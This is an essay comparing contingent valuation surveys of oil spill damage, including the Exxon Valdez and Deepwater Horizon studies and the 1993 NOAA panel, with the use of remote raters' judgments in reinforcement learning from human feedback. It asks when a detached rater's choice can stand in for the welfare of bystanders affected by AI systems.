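# Stated preferences of remote raters and the interests of people affected by AI systems

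## Surveys of value, ratings of AI behaviour, and the people affected

AI companies train and test their systems partly on the judgments of raters, who compare two recordings of a system's behaviour and say which is better. Raters are also called annotators or labellers. They usually work far from where the system operates and do not live with its effects. Many of the people affected are bystanders, who neither rate the system nor chose to use it.

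Whether a rater's judgment can stand in for a bystander's welfare is a measurement problem, and economists have long worked on a similar one. Since the 1980s they have argued over contingent valuation, a survey method in which people say what they would pay for a described change that has no market price, such as the protection of a remote coast. The debate led to experiments, consistency tests and, in 1993, a set of rules from an expert panel.

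### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer or would pay, as when someone tells an interviewer that quiet matters to them. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from an actual choice, such as paying a higher rent for a flat on a quiet street. Economists tend to trust choices more than statements, because the flat costs the tenant extra money every month, while answering the interviewer takes only a few minutes.

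Economists can sometimes infer the value of a good from people's behaviour, even when the good has no price. Hunters may pay little or nothing to enter a forest, but they spend time and money to get there, and those costs indicate what the visit is worth to them. In 1963, Robert K. Davis surveyed hunters and tourists in the Maine woods in one of the first practical uses of contingent valuation. He found that their answers agreed fairly well with an estimate based on travel costs.

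This kind of check is possible only where a value leaves some trace in what people do. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) starts from a case with no such trace, in which a person would give something up to protect a wilderness that they will never visit, and perhaps nobody else will either. Economists call this passive-use value, the value a person places on something they never use. A visitor to the coast buys petrol, and a family that wants clean air near home pays more for a house, so spending on travel and housing shows what they want. Someone in Ohio who is glad that a bay in Alaska is clean doesn't buy anything or move house because of it. No firm can charge them for the clean bay either, because nobody can stop them from benefiting in this way.

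A single-issue referendum would record such values. Carson points out that the United States holds no national referendums of this kind and few state or local ones. Economists in the 1940s concluded that a survey of a representative sample could substitute for one.

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in 1989, a team that included Carson estimated that the American public would have paid about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Other economists estimated the direct loss from missed recreation in the sound at $4 million. Almost all of the difference is value that people stated and that researchers could not confirm from purchases or trips.

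### A contingent valuation survey, step by step

The survey usually measures willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a good or avoid a harm. The interviewer first describes the problem and a programme that the government is considering to deal with it. This description has to make sense to a respondent who never finished high school, and it can be long. The Exxon Valdez questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus 14 pages of maps and photographs and 10 of cards and figures.

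The interviewer then names an amount that the household would owe if the programme went ahead, and says how the government would collect it, typically through a tax or a utility bill. The payment has to be compulsory, because with a voluntary fund a respondent could say yes to get the programme started and later leave others to pay. The respondent votes yes or no at that price, then answers debriefing questions that help the researchers judge how many people disbelieved some part of the story.

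A single yes shows only that the programme is worth at least the stated price to that household. Researchers therefore give different prices to different respondents, at random, and watch how the share of yes votes falls as the price rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme to protect a coast would cost each household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, and that 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent of respondents vote yes at those prices. Then 10 percent of households value the programme at $120 or more, another 20 percent at between $60 and $120, and so on down. If the researchers count every household at the lowest value that fits the votes, the average is

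0.10 × $120 + 0.20 × $60 + 0.20 × $30 + 0.20 × $10 = $32.

In a region of 5 million households, the total is $160 million. A government can compare this with the cost of the programme, and a court can compare it with the damage from a spill. Multiplying also scales up errors, so if respondents overstate their value by $5 on average, the total is $25 million too high.

Thousands of such studies exist, from more than 130 countries, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has used the method to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act. Carson defends the method by arguing that respondents have the same incentive to answer truthfully as voters in a binding referendum, as long as they think that the government might take the results into account and that they will have to pay if the programme goes ahead. Experiments are needed to test how far real respondents fit this description.

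In economic theory, the right measure of a harm is often willingness to accept, the least a person would take as compensation for bearing it. Carson treats this as the correct measure for an oil spill. Willingness to accept is generally higher than willingness to pay for the same good, so a survey that asks what people would pay will tend to understate the loss.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

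Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that a model of human ratings scores highly. Developers use it for goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. Much later work built on the version that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games.

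Their raters, mostly contractors, saw two clips side by side, each lasting one to two seconds. They could choose either clip, declare a tie, or press "can't tell". The researchers left pairs marked "can't tell" out of the data. Answers took three to five seconds on average. The researchers used these answers to train a reward model, a neural network that gives any stretch of behaviour a numerical score. The robot or game program then learned by trial and error to produce behaviour that the reward model scored highly, and the raters compared clips of its new behaviour.

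The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If clip A has the score r_A and clip B the score r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance that A wins depends on how far its score is above B's. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point about 73 percent, and a lead of three points about 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues (2017) compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win. To fit the model, a computer adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

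Only the difference between scores matters in this formula. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and that the preferred item only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, not good or correct. The scores therefore have no unit and no natural zero. A survey total in dollars can show that a programme is worth less than it costs, whereas a reward score can rank two ways of passing a pedestrian without indicating that both are unacceptable.

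The simulated robots trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. The Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no scoring rule existed, using 900 comparisons they made themselves in less than an hour. Much of the method's appeal is that a few hours of human attention steered many more hours of machine behaviour.

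Some details of the set-up matter more when a system can affect bystanders than they did when a simulated robot was learning backflips. The instructions told contractors to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only events they saw in the clip. Christiano and colleagues also removed the standard robot tasks' penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, reasoning that a human supervisor cannot see torque. In a simulation, this harms nobody. But when a real machine operates among people, an effect that the clip does not show can influence the score only if the rater guesses at it. Raters of Atari games had to play the game for five minutes before judging any clips, because short clips are hard to interpret for someone who has never played.

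### What has changed since 2017

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, where raters usually compare two written answers to the same request instead of two film clips. If several raters judge the same pair, developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority vote, before fitting the reward model. Coyne (2026) treats this step separately in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* because it determines what happens to disagreement between raters.

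Human choices are now one source of training signal among several. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. *RubricHub*, a 2026 paper on training data, reports that the program typically checks whether code passes its tests or whether a mathematical solution is correct, and that the approach is limited to tasks with a clear right answer.

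For tasks without one, developers increasingly let a language model do the rating. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model compares two answers using written principles. Rubrics split the judgment further into separate items. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which deals with feedback on school essays, a language model decides whether the text satisfies each item on a weighted list, and those decisions determine the reward. Cost is a large part of the attraction. Lambert puts a human preference judgment at a dollar or more and one from an AI model at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but not very biased and AI data is the reverse, so an AI judge's mistakes are likely to recur in the same direction.

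AI developers still use human raters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, workers on data platforms help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 model partly on material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. Outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models.

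Replacing human raters with sensors, rubrics or AI judges makes less difference to a bystander than it might seem. A sensor can verify that a robot kept half a metre away from a pedestrian, but somebody has to decide whether half a metre is enough. With a rubric, whoever wrote it makes that decision. An AI judge is at least as removed from the pedestrian's situation as the contractor it replaces.

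### Rater, user and bystander

For example, a robot delivering a customer's groceries might overtake a pedestrian on a city pavement without slowing down, leaving perhaps thirty centimetres between them. Some days later, a paid worker in another country watches the robot's video of this alongside a second video, in which the robot brakes, waits for the pedestrian to move aside and arrives later. The worker picks one of the two and moves on to the next pair.

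The customer is the user, a person who chooses to use or direct the system. The worker is the rater, and the pedestrian is the bystander. These are roles, not types of people, so the worker may well become a bystander when walking home past a similar robot. The roles also apply to systems other than robots. When a landlord has a chatbot draft a letter to a tenant, the landlord is the user and the tenant is the bystander.

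A company can learn a lot about what its customers want from whether they order again, complain or switch to another service. The pedestrian is not a party to the sale, and economists call an effect on someone outside a transaction an externality. The pedestrian might take another street next time, but no sales record will show it, and most people keep to their route because they have to get to work. The pedestrian's interest is therefore missing from the market's records, as passive-use value is, but for a different reason. The person in Ohio never encounters the bay, whereas the pedestrian was right beside the robot, knows whether they heard it coming and could be asked.

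Asking the pedestrian also has difficulties. Asking what they would pay for the robot to leave more room assumes that the robot has the right to the pavement, while asking what they would accept to put up with it passing so close assumes that the pedestrian does. The second question is better for a harm, by the same reasoning as for the oil spill, and will probably produce a larger figure.

The two practices differ mainly in whose value the answer is about. A respondent in a contingent valuation survey reports how much of their own income the coast is worth to them. The worker who compares the two films has no stake in that pavement, and the developer is not asking about the worker's own interests. The choice matters to the developer as a judgment on behalf of someone else, whether that is the company, the public or the people in the film (accounts of what ratings are for differ on this).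 If it is meant to be on behalf of the pedestrian, it is a proxy judgment, which is one person's report of how good or bad something is for another.

A proxy judgment can fail in two ways. The worker's click may not express what the worker thinks, a problem economists have studied in their own surveys. The worker's opinion may also not match how the pass affected the pedestrian. Carson's argument about incentives doesn't help with either problem, because the worker pays nothing whichever film wins. The question is therefore when, if ever, a detached rater's judgment is a valid proxy for a bystander's welfare.

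## The oil spill cases and the expert panel of 1993

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground on a reef in Prince William Sound. It spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in less than five hours, and by August the oil had spread over nearly 10,000 square miles of water. Most Americans had never been near the sound, so the wider public lost mainly passive-use value. Exxon could owe money for that loss only if the law recognised it and somebody measured it.

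### Passive-use losses in law

In 1986 the Department of the Interior issued rules for valuing the damage that spills do to natural resources. Ten states, three environmental organisations and several industry parties challenged the rules in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*. The D.C. Circuit (1989), a federal appeals court, decided the case less than four months after the spill. It held that polluters owe compensation for lost passive-use value if that value can be reliably measured. It also found no justification for the department's ranking of valuation methods, which put contingent valuation last. According to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), the court also struck down a rule that limited damages to the cost of restoration or the lost use value, whichever was less.

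In *Natural Resource Damages in the Wake of the Ohio and Colorado Decisions*, Olson (1989) writes that the decision substantially increased companies' liability. It soon affected cases that didn't involve oil. In 1992, a federal court in Utah rejected a proposed settlement over polluted groundwater, partly because the settlement left out passive-use losses (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*).

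The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires whoever is responsible for a spill to pay for restoring or replacing the damaged resources, for their lost value until they recover, and for the reasonable cost of assessing the damage. Public officials called trustees claim this money on the public's behalf. Surveys matter mainly for estimating the lost value, since a coast may take years to recover and people who care about it from a distance lose something in the meantime. The Act left the rules for measuring such losses to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

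### The Exxon Valdez survey

Alaska commissioned a contingent valuation survey for its case against Exxon. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) describes 18 months of preparation, with seven focus groups and four pilot surveys, before the final interviews began in January 1991. The survey firm chose 1,599 homes at random from across the United States. Of the occupied homes where someone spoke English, 75 percent took part, which gave 1,043 interviews.

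By chance, the sample included no household in Alaska, so nobody who lived beside the oiled shore was surveyed. The answers therefore measure almost pure passive-use value. This suited the purpose, because fishing businesses and others with private losses made their own claims.

Each interview took about 40 minutes, nearly half of which was spent on description. Respondents learned that searchers had found 22,600 dead birds, that the true toll was between 75,000 and 150,000, that no bird species faced extinction and that the populations would recover within three to five years. The interviewer then said that, without new measures, another spill with similar effects would almost certainly happen within ten years. Under a programme to prevent this damage, two large Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the sound. Oil companies would pay a special tax towards the programme, and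 each household would also pay a one-time tax.

Before the vote, the interviewer read out reasons that other people had given for voting no, for instance that the programme would protect only one part of the country. Each respondent then heard one of four prices. The programme received yes votes from 67 percent of respondents at $10, 52 percent at $30, 51 percent at $60 and 34 percent at $120. Those who voted yes then heard a higher price, and the others heard a lower one.

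From both answers, the team estimated a median of $31, the price at which half of all households would vote yes. They multiplied this by the number of English-speaking households, about 90 million, to get $2.8 billion. Strictly, a national total should use the mean, because households with high values add to the sum. Carson and colleagues later calculated $4.9 billion from the lowest mean consistent with the votes, and $7.2 billion from a mean based on a fitted curve. The team had preferred the median because it depended much less on statistical assumptions. When two options seemed equally sound, they generally chose the one that would give the lower figure. For example, they counted "not sure" as a no and showed no pictures of oiled birds.

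Many respondents did not accept everything they were told. About half expected either more or less damage than the interviewer had described, and a third thought that the escort ships would prevent only some of the damage or none. Almost a fifth volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay. When the team corrected for all three, the median rose from $30 to $48. For this correction, the team assumed that these people would otherwise have voted like similar respondents who had accepted the description. A second organisation repeated the survey two years later and got almost identical estimates, so the answers were stable, but they could still have been too high.

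Exxon settled in 1991, so no court ruled on the survey. It paid $1 billion in damages and restitution and spent about $2 billion on response and restoration. The Coast Guard later adopted a programme much like the one respondents had voted on, and consumers across the country pay for it through oil prices. Soon afterwards, a tanker with steering trouble came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort ship pushed it away.

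### The critics' case

After the settlement, Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute commissioned studies of the reliability of contingent valuation, according to an article in the magazine *Choices* (1993). Economists presented some of them in Washington in April 1992, and Jerry Hausman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology edited the resulting book, published in 1993. According to Carson, the book's overall conclusion was that the method is unreliable.

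The critics argued that respondents do not report what a particular good is worth to them. In an experiment by William Desvousges and colleagues, people offered as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Kemp and Maxwell questioned whether people consider how much money they have for all causes before naming an amount for one. Peter Diamond and Hausman pointed out that when asked an open question, many people offer nothing and others name a sizeable sum, as they do when giving to charity. They concluded that the answers reflect warm glow, the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and so indicate approval of a programme without measuring its value. If they were right, the $2.8 billion estimate might have been much the same for a far smaller spill.

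Exxon helped to pay for the critical research and Alaska paid for the survey, so the findings on both sides have to be judged by their methods.

### The panel's six worries

NOAA had to decide whether its rules should allow such surveys. Its general counsel convened a panel of six social scientists, chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both winners of the Nobel prize in economics. Solow and another member, the survey researcher Howard Schuman, had advised on the Alaska survey, though they had no responsibility for decisions about it.

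The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) noted that it is usually impossible to check a passive-use value against behaviour, so the panel took inconsistent answers seriously. In a study by Daniel Kahneman, people said they would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. The panel accepted that each further lake may be worth less than the one before, but not that the value should drop almost to nothing after a substantial first amount. It argued that any damage figure would be arbitrary without some assumption of rationality, and that "some form of internal consistency is the least we would need" where nobody can verify the answers from outside.

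It is hard to judge intuitively what total would be reasonable, so the size of the totals did not in itself trouble the panel. Its second worry was that a household willing to pay $50 to prevent each of the many possible spills, leaks and polluted views could soon commit more than its income. Its third worry, which followed from the second, was that few surveys had firmly reminded respondents that their money was limited.

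The panel also doubted that respondents always absorb and believe what they are told. If an interviewer says that a river will recover in two years, a respondent who thinks the authorities always play down such accidents will answer with a worse accident in mind than the one described. Researchers can't detect this from a yes or no answer.

The fifth worry concerned whose values to count. After another spill, from the barge Nestucca, researchers interviewed only households in Washington State and British Columbia, possibly because the state and the province had paid for the study. The choice of which households to count can change the total as much as the amount per household does. The last worry was warm glow, which the panel thought could be very damaging to the method.

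### The panel's rules

People seldom have to put a price on a public good in daily life, so the panel expected answers to an open question to depend on trivial details. Anyone who took the question seriously could also see that naming a huge sum would make a point and cost them nothing. Arrow and colleagues preferred a referendum question, in which people vote for or against a programme that would cost them a stated amount in tax. Americans know such votes from school bond issues, and a person who would not pay the stated amount has no strategic reason to vote yes.

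Respondents may still vote yes to please the interviewer, or no because they dislike taxes. The panel suggested testing for the interviewer's influence by letting some respondents put their vote in a sealed box or mail it. It also said interviewers should ask all respondents why they voted as they did.

The panel wanted respondents to have an explicit "no-answer" option. It noted that in national surveys, close to a quarter of people choose "don't know" on most attitude questions when interviewers offer it, but the same people express an opinion when it isn't offered. The panel also wanted interviewers to ask why people declined to answer, because finding the two options equally good is different from needing more information or being bored.

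Where the design or analysis left room for choice, the panel favoured the option that tends to give a lower value. It therefore recommended asking about willingness to pay, even though it, too, considered willingness to accept the correct measure. The panel believed that people overstate what they would pay, and that cautious choices might offset this or even overcorrect for it. It saw no mechanical way to correct the answers, so nobody could tell which of the two would happen.

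The panel wanted interviewers to remind respondents forcefully, just before the vote, of undamaged substitutes such as similar coasts elsewhere. It also wanted photographs tested even more carefully than text, because a dramatic picture can affect people more than the rest of the questionnaire. The Alaska team had left out pictures of oiled birds, but the panel faulted it for not testing the effects of the pictures it did show and for not sufficiently checking whether respondents believed in the recovery.

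All this requires long in-person interviews. The panel accepted the cost and expected trustees to use the method only for relatively large spills.

### The burden of proof

The panel placed the burden of proof on those who design a survey. They had to show, through pretests or other experiments, that it did not suffer from the known problems. Any of five faults would make its findings "unreliable":

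- Many people do not respond to the survey, or to the valuation question.
- The answers do not respond adequately to the size of the environmental damage.
- Respondents do not understand the task.
- Respondents do not believe that the resource will fully recover as described.
- The survey does not follow up yes and no votes, or respondents do not explain them by the cost or value of the programme.

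Even the best surveys of the time could not meet some of the panel's other goals, such as separating the value of a programme from warm glow and showing that respondents considered how quickly a resource would recover. The panel still concluded that surveys which followed its guidelines could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process", and that they did not have to meet every guideline completely.

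The panel reached this conclusion by comparing the surveys with evidence that people already use. Companies rely on market research about products that do not exist yet, and courts award damages for other losses based on imperfect estimates. The panel judged a good contingent valuation survey to be about as reliable. It also expected the estimate to be challenged at trial. The defendant would argue that more attention to substitutes would have lowered it, and the trustees would answer that they had already been cautious. A judge or jury would then weigh the survey alongside expert testimony, whereas a figure that goes straight into a calculation with nobody to contest it is not tested this way.

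The panel also proposed a cheaper method for later cases. Market researchers had found that surveys are better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand, so the panel suggested that the government set standard damage figures for a few reference spills, real or invented, from small to large. A jury of experts could set these figures with the help of several full surveys. After a new spill, respondents would only have to say whether they would pay more or less to prevent it than to prevent Standard Spill A, or whether the amount would fall between those for B and C.

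Suppose the jury had valued the damage from spill B at $1 billion and from spill C at $3 billion (both figures are invented). If respondents place the new spill halfway between them, its damage comes to about $2 billion. The respondents' comparisons alone would only rank the spills, as choices between film clips rank behaviour. The jury's figures are used to convert that ranking into dollars.

### Some number or no number

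In 1994 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a debate on the method. Michael Hanemann, a member of the Alaska team, defended it. Diamond and Hausman argued that having some number is no better than having none. In their view, the country would rely on Congress either way, and the only choice was whether to carry out a survey first.

In *From Dubious to Hopeless*, published in the same journal, Hausman (2012) recalls having been less pessimistic than Diamond in 1994, but now agrees that the method is hopeless. People still overstate what they would pay, and willingness to pay is still far below willingness to accept. The third problem, which Hausman considers the hardest to solve, is the embedding effect, in which people offer about as much for one good as for a much larger package that contains it. Hausman takes this as a sign that respondents are often "essentially inventing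 their answers on the fly".

Hausman imagines three groups. The first values Prince William Sound. The second is told that this sound is already safe and values a fictitious Prince Andrew Sound. The third values both together. Hausman expects the third group to offer hardly more than either of the others, so the two separate values would add up to far more than the third group's value for the pair.

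Carson, writing in the same issue, answers that standard theory predicts a gap between what people would pay for a public good and what they would accept as compensation for losing it, if the good has few close substitutes. Income limits what people can pay, but not the compensation they would require. The gap also appears in tests with real markets. On embedding, Carson notes that students have failed a similar adding-up test with coffee and pizza, which suggests that survey respondents are no more inconsistent than shoppers. Still, the government may get a different total for several coasts depending on whether it asks about them together or one at a time.

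Hausman also complains that whenever a survey gives implausible results, its defenders blame that survey rather than the method. The complaint is fair if they choose their standards after seeing the results. The panel's list of faults partly answers it by naming in advance some results that would count against a survey.

The harder disagreement is about what to do without a survey. Carson argues that the alternative to a survey is to value at zero something the public cares about, which is "never likely to be the right choice". Hausman would give surveys no weight, but he does not want officials to ignore the damage. He says trustees can use habitat equivalency analysis to work out the spending needed to restore the environment, and elected politicians can decide the rest.

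Carson accepts that replacing lost habitat may work for small damage, if the replacement is nearby and very similar. For large damage, he objects that the method measures habitat and has no direct link to the public's welfare. At the extreme, someone could destroy all the wetlands in San Francisco Bay and compensate by restoring prairie in Nebraska. Carson and colleagues had also argued in 2003 that trustees cannot know how much extra habitat makes up for years of loss unless they know how much the public values the habitat.

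Trustees who decide this without asking the public make a proxy judgment. Arrow and colleagues were cautious about what experts contribute, since any expertise officials have is "about the means and cost of providing public goods". They still recommended comparing some surveys with the views of an expert panel, to check whether respondents were well informed.

Hausman's preference for no number is most persuasive when a survey's errors are large but no one knows how large. An official who knows that a value is missing can allow for it, but a figure in billions may look more certain than it is. The article in *Choices* adopts the opposite presumption, that the method would have to perform very poorly before measurement error outweighed the principled reasons for counting these losses.

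Other economists took positions between the two. Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, reviewed the research since 1989 and set out criteria for judging the method's validity. Carson cites their finding that surveys compare well with actual votes on similar proposals. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, argued that dismissing the method was unwarranted, but did not consider the debate settled in its favour. One of them, Whitehead (2013), stressed on the journal's website that Hausman had reviewed the research "selectively", a word Hausman also used to describe his own review.

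### The BP survey

The Deepwater Horizon accident of 2010 released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, by a federal judge's estimate. NOAA and the other trustees commissioned a new national survey. The team included Carson and Hanemann, as well as Kevin Boyle, who had worked with Desvousges on the bird experiment.

Interviewers spoke to 3,656 people in their homes between October 2013 and July 2014. Respondents heard that another spill would happen within 15 years, and voted on a programme that would prevent the damage in return for a one-time tax. One group heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The other also heard about injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The table gives the percentage who voted yes.

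| One-time tax | $15 | $65 | $135 | $265 | $435 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter list of injuries | 52 | 44 | 36 | 28 | 24 |
| Longer list of injuries | 58 | 49 | 38 | 35 | 28 |

Support fell as the tax rose, and at every tax level it was higher for the longer list. The team put the average value at no less than $136 per household for the shorter list and $153 for the longer one, a rise of about 12 percent. Economists disagree about how large such a rise should be. Multiplying $153 by 113 million households gives a total of $17.2 billion for the longer list.

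This total depends heavily on people who accepted the highest tax. Applying the method of the coast example to the bottom row of the table gives an average of about $152, of which $122 comes from the 28 percent who voted yes at $435. The median is below $65, because fewer than half voted yes at that price. Using the median, as the Alaska team had, would have given a total of at most about $7.3 billion.

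Only 48 percent of the sample took part, compared with 75 percent in the Alaska survey, and a low response rate was one of the five faults the panel listed. The team mailed a questionnaire to households that had not completed an interview, and about half of them returned it.

BP settled in April 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The decisions behind the settlement are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the survey influenced it.

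## What a rater's judgment would have to measure

A rater who compares two films of a delivery robot answers a vaguer question than the respondents in the oil spill surveys did. The rater may pick the film they liked more, the one where the robot behaved as they think robots should, or the one they think was better for the pedestrian. The developer records the same click in each case, but only the last judgment is about the pedestrian's welfare.

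### Kinds of preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several meanings of "preference". A welfare preference concerns only what is good for the person who holds it. An all-things-considered preference is a judgment about what is best overall, taking into account what is fair, legal or owed to others. An elicited preference is whatever answer a training method collects, and it may reflect either of these or something else.

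A pedestrian can have a welfare preference for the robot to wait and still think, all things considered, that it should squeeze past if it is carrying insulin to someone ill. If a researcher asks only which film the pedestrian prefers, the pedestrian could honestly give either answer, and the researcher would not know which preference it expressed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. These answers are a fair measure of the users' immediate welfare but a poor guide to what is right overall, because nobody asked the copyright holders. The researchers consider giving those holders a veto as one possible remedy.

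Ratings of harmfulness are a less direct measure of anyone's welfare. A rater who marks an answer as harmful is judging it against a standard, much as a person can call a knife good without wanting one. If most raters do not notice that a remark demeans some group, a system that learns from their equally weighted votes will keep making such remarks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could choose raters from the people most directly affected, partly because those people tend to know more about the effects. They treat elicited preferences as information about what matters, but this does not establish when that information is reliable.

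### Preferences as evidence of welfare

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (not Jerry Hausman, the economist who called contingent valuation hopeless) and McPherson argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009) that welfare can't simply be the satisfaction of preferences, because people don't always want what is in their own interest, and false beliefs can make them prefer what is worse for them. Preferences can still be evidence of welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them.

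Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions for treating a person's choice as evidence of what is good for them. The person must have true beliefs about the options, must be competent at judging what is good for them, and must be choosing with their own well-being in mind. In Hersch's example, someone drinks something that contains arsenic. They may not know what arsenic is, or they may be in no state to judge whether death would be good for them. They may also understand everything and drink it to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned. In each case, an observer would be wrong to take the choice as evidence that the drink was good for this person.

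For a rater, the conditions must refer to someone else. The rater must have true beliefs about what happened to the pedestrian, be competent at judging what is good for the pedestrian, and choose with the pedestrian's well-being in mind. People choosing for themselves often meet such conditions without trying, since they know their own situation and have a reason to care about it. A rater meets them only if the developer supplies the information and asks the right question.

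Sometimes, though, the rater has more accurate beliefs about the danger than the person who was in it. A pedestrian wearing headphones may never learn that the robot missed their heel by a few centimetres, while the rater can see it clearly on film.

Anyone who applies these conditions needs some idea of what is good for people in order to tell a competent judge from a bad one. Daniel Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch reads this as a way to identify the kinds of situation in which people judge well, so that policy-makers can trust their choices in similar situations where no platitude gives the answer. By this reasoning, raters are most trustworthy about collisions, which everybody knows are bad. But the developer hardly needs raters for collisions and needs them more for cases such as a gap of thirty centimetres, where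 no platitude applies and their competence is harder to establish.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the account is incomplete until someone shows that self-interested preferences are reliable enough as evidence. Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures equally well, such as surveys of life satisfaction, so the account gives no way to choose between measures when they disagree. For example, a pedestrian might keep using the street where the robots run, which suggests that they don't mind much, but tell an interviewer that the robots frighten them.

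*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) argues for a rival theory, that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their informed preferences. The dispute matters for contingent valuation, where respondents report their own preferences, but it changes little for raters. On either theory, the pedestrian's preferences bear on the pedestrian's welfare more directly than anyone else's do, and a stranger's preference between two films is at most evidence of what the pedestrian prefers.

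Daniel Hausman argues in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012) that there is little reason to satisfy preferences if they are poor evidence of welfare. A developer that trains on ratings that are not evidence of anybody's welfare would therefore need another reason to follow them.

### Consumers and citizens

People's preferences can come from their views about how society should be run. In *At the Monument to General Meade* (2000), Sagoff describes teaching a seminar at Gettysburg College and, to provoke the class, proposing that the Civil War battlefield there be auctioned to the highest bidder. A student objected that the National Park Service had a duty to the soldiers who died there. Sagoff replied that economists could take her preference, and therefore her welfare, into account by finding out what she would pay to protect the site. She answered that she had been describing what she thought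 society ought to do, not her own well-being.

The student was judging as a citizen, but the survey would have treated her answer as a consumer's. Sagoff objects that economists count a conviction as a benefit to the person who holds it. According to a review of his later book, *Price, Principle, and the Environment*, he holds that satisfying preferences has no connection with well-being. Daniel Hausman is more moderate and allows for a connection whenever the conditions hold. Both would leave the student's answer out of a measure of her welfare, because she did not have her own good in mind when she gave it.

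Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to select the clip "in which better things happen", which allows both kinds of judgment. One rater may choose the clip in which the robot waits, because they think machines should give way to people. This is a respectable opinion about how robots should behave on pavements, but it does not show whether this pedestrian minded. Another rater, who often orders groceries, may choose the clip in which the food arrives sooner.

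Some economists want to count people's concern for others as part of welfare. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a paper on equity in welfare economics, quotes Fehr and Charness's review of experiments, in which they say it makes little sense to design policy as if everyone cared only about their own consumption. If a close pass upsets a rater, this approach would count the distress as a loss to the rater. An economist might add that to the pedestrian's loss, with some risk of counting the same harm twice. It cannot replace the pedestrian's loss, because the pass would be just as frightening to the pedestrian if every rater were indifferent.

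Someone still has to judge what is best overall. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argue that AI assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles reached through fair public deliberation. On this view, the pedestrian's welfare is one claim among several and may sometimes be outweighed. But weighing these claims requires knowing roughly how large each one is, so a judgment about what is best overall depends on a separate measure of the pedestrian's loss.

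### Three models of what ratings are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles that ratings can play: extension, evidence and authority. The roles differ in why a developer should pay attention to a rating it disagrees with.

Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time to look at. Coyne's main example is the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, in which the researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They hired raters partly on whether applicants agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. Designers using the extension model have no reason to defer to a rater who they think got a case wrong. If the designers misjudge what it is like to be overtaken by a robot, a rater who applies their judgment perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

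Under the evidence model, a rating gives the designers a reason to believe something they might not have known. It may concern a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or the views of a community, such as whether people find a word offensive. A rating measures a bystander's welfare only when it is evidence of how the system's behaviour affected that bystander. If ratings show that most people in a city find thirty centimetres acceptable, they are evidence of a social norm, which may be a bad one for a pedestrian with a walking stick.

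Under the authority model, raters settle a question because of who they are, somewhat like a small legislature. Their decision gives the developer a reason to act, but not evidence that the decision is correct. Coyne thinks a lone annotator lacks this authority. A group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by their decision.

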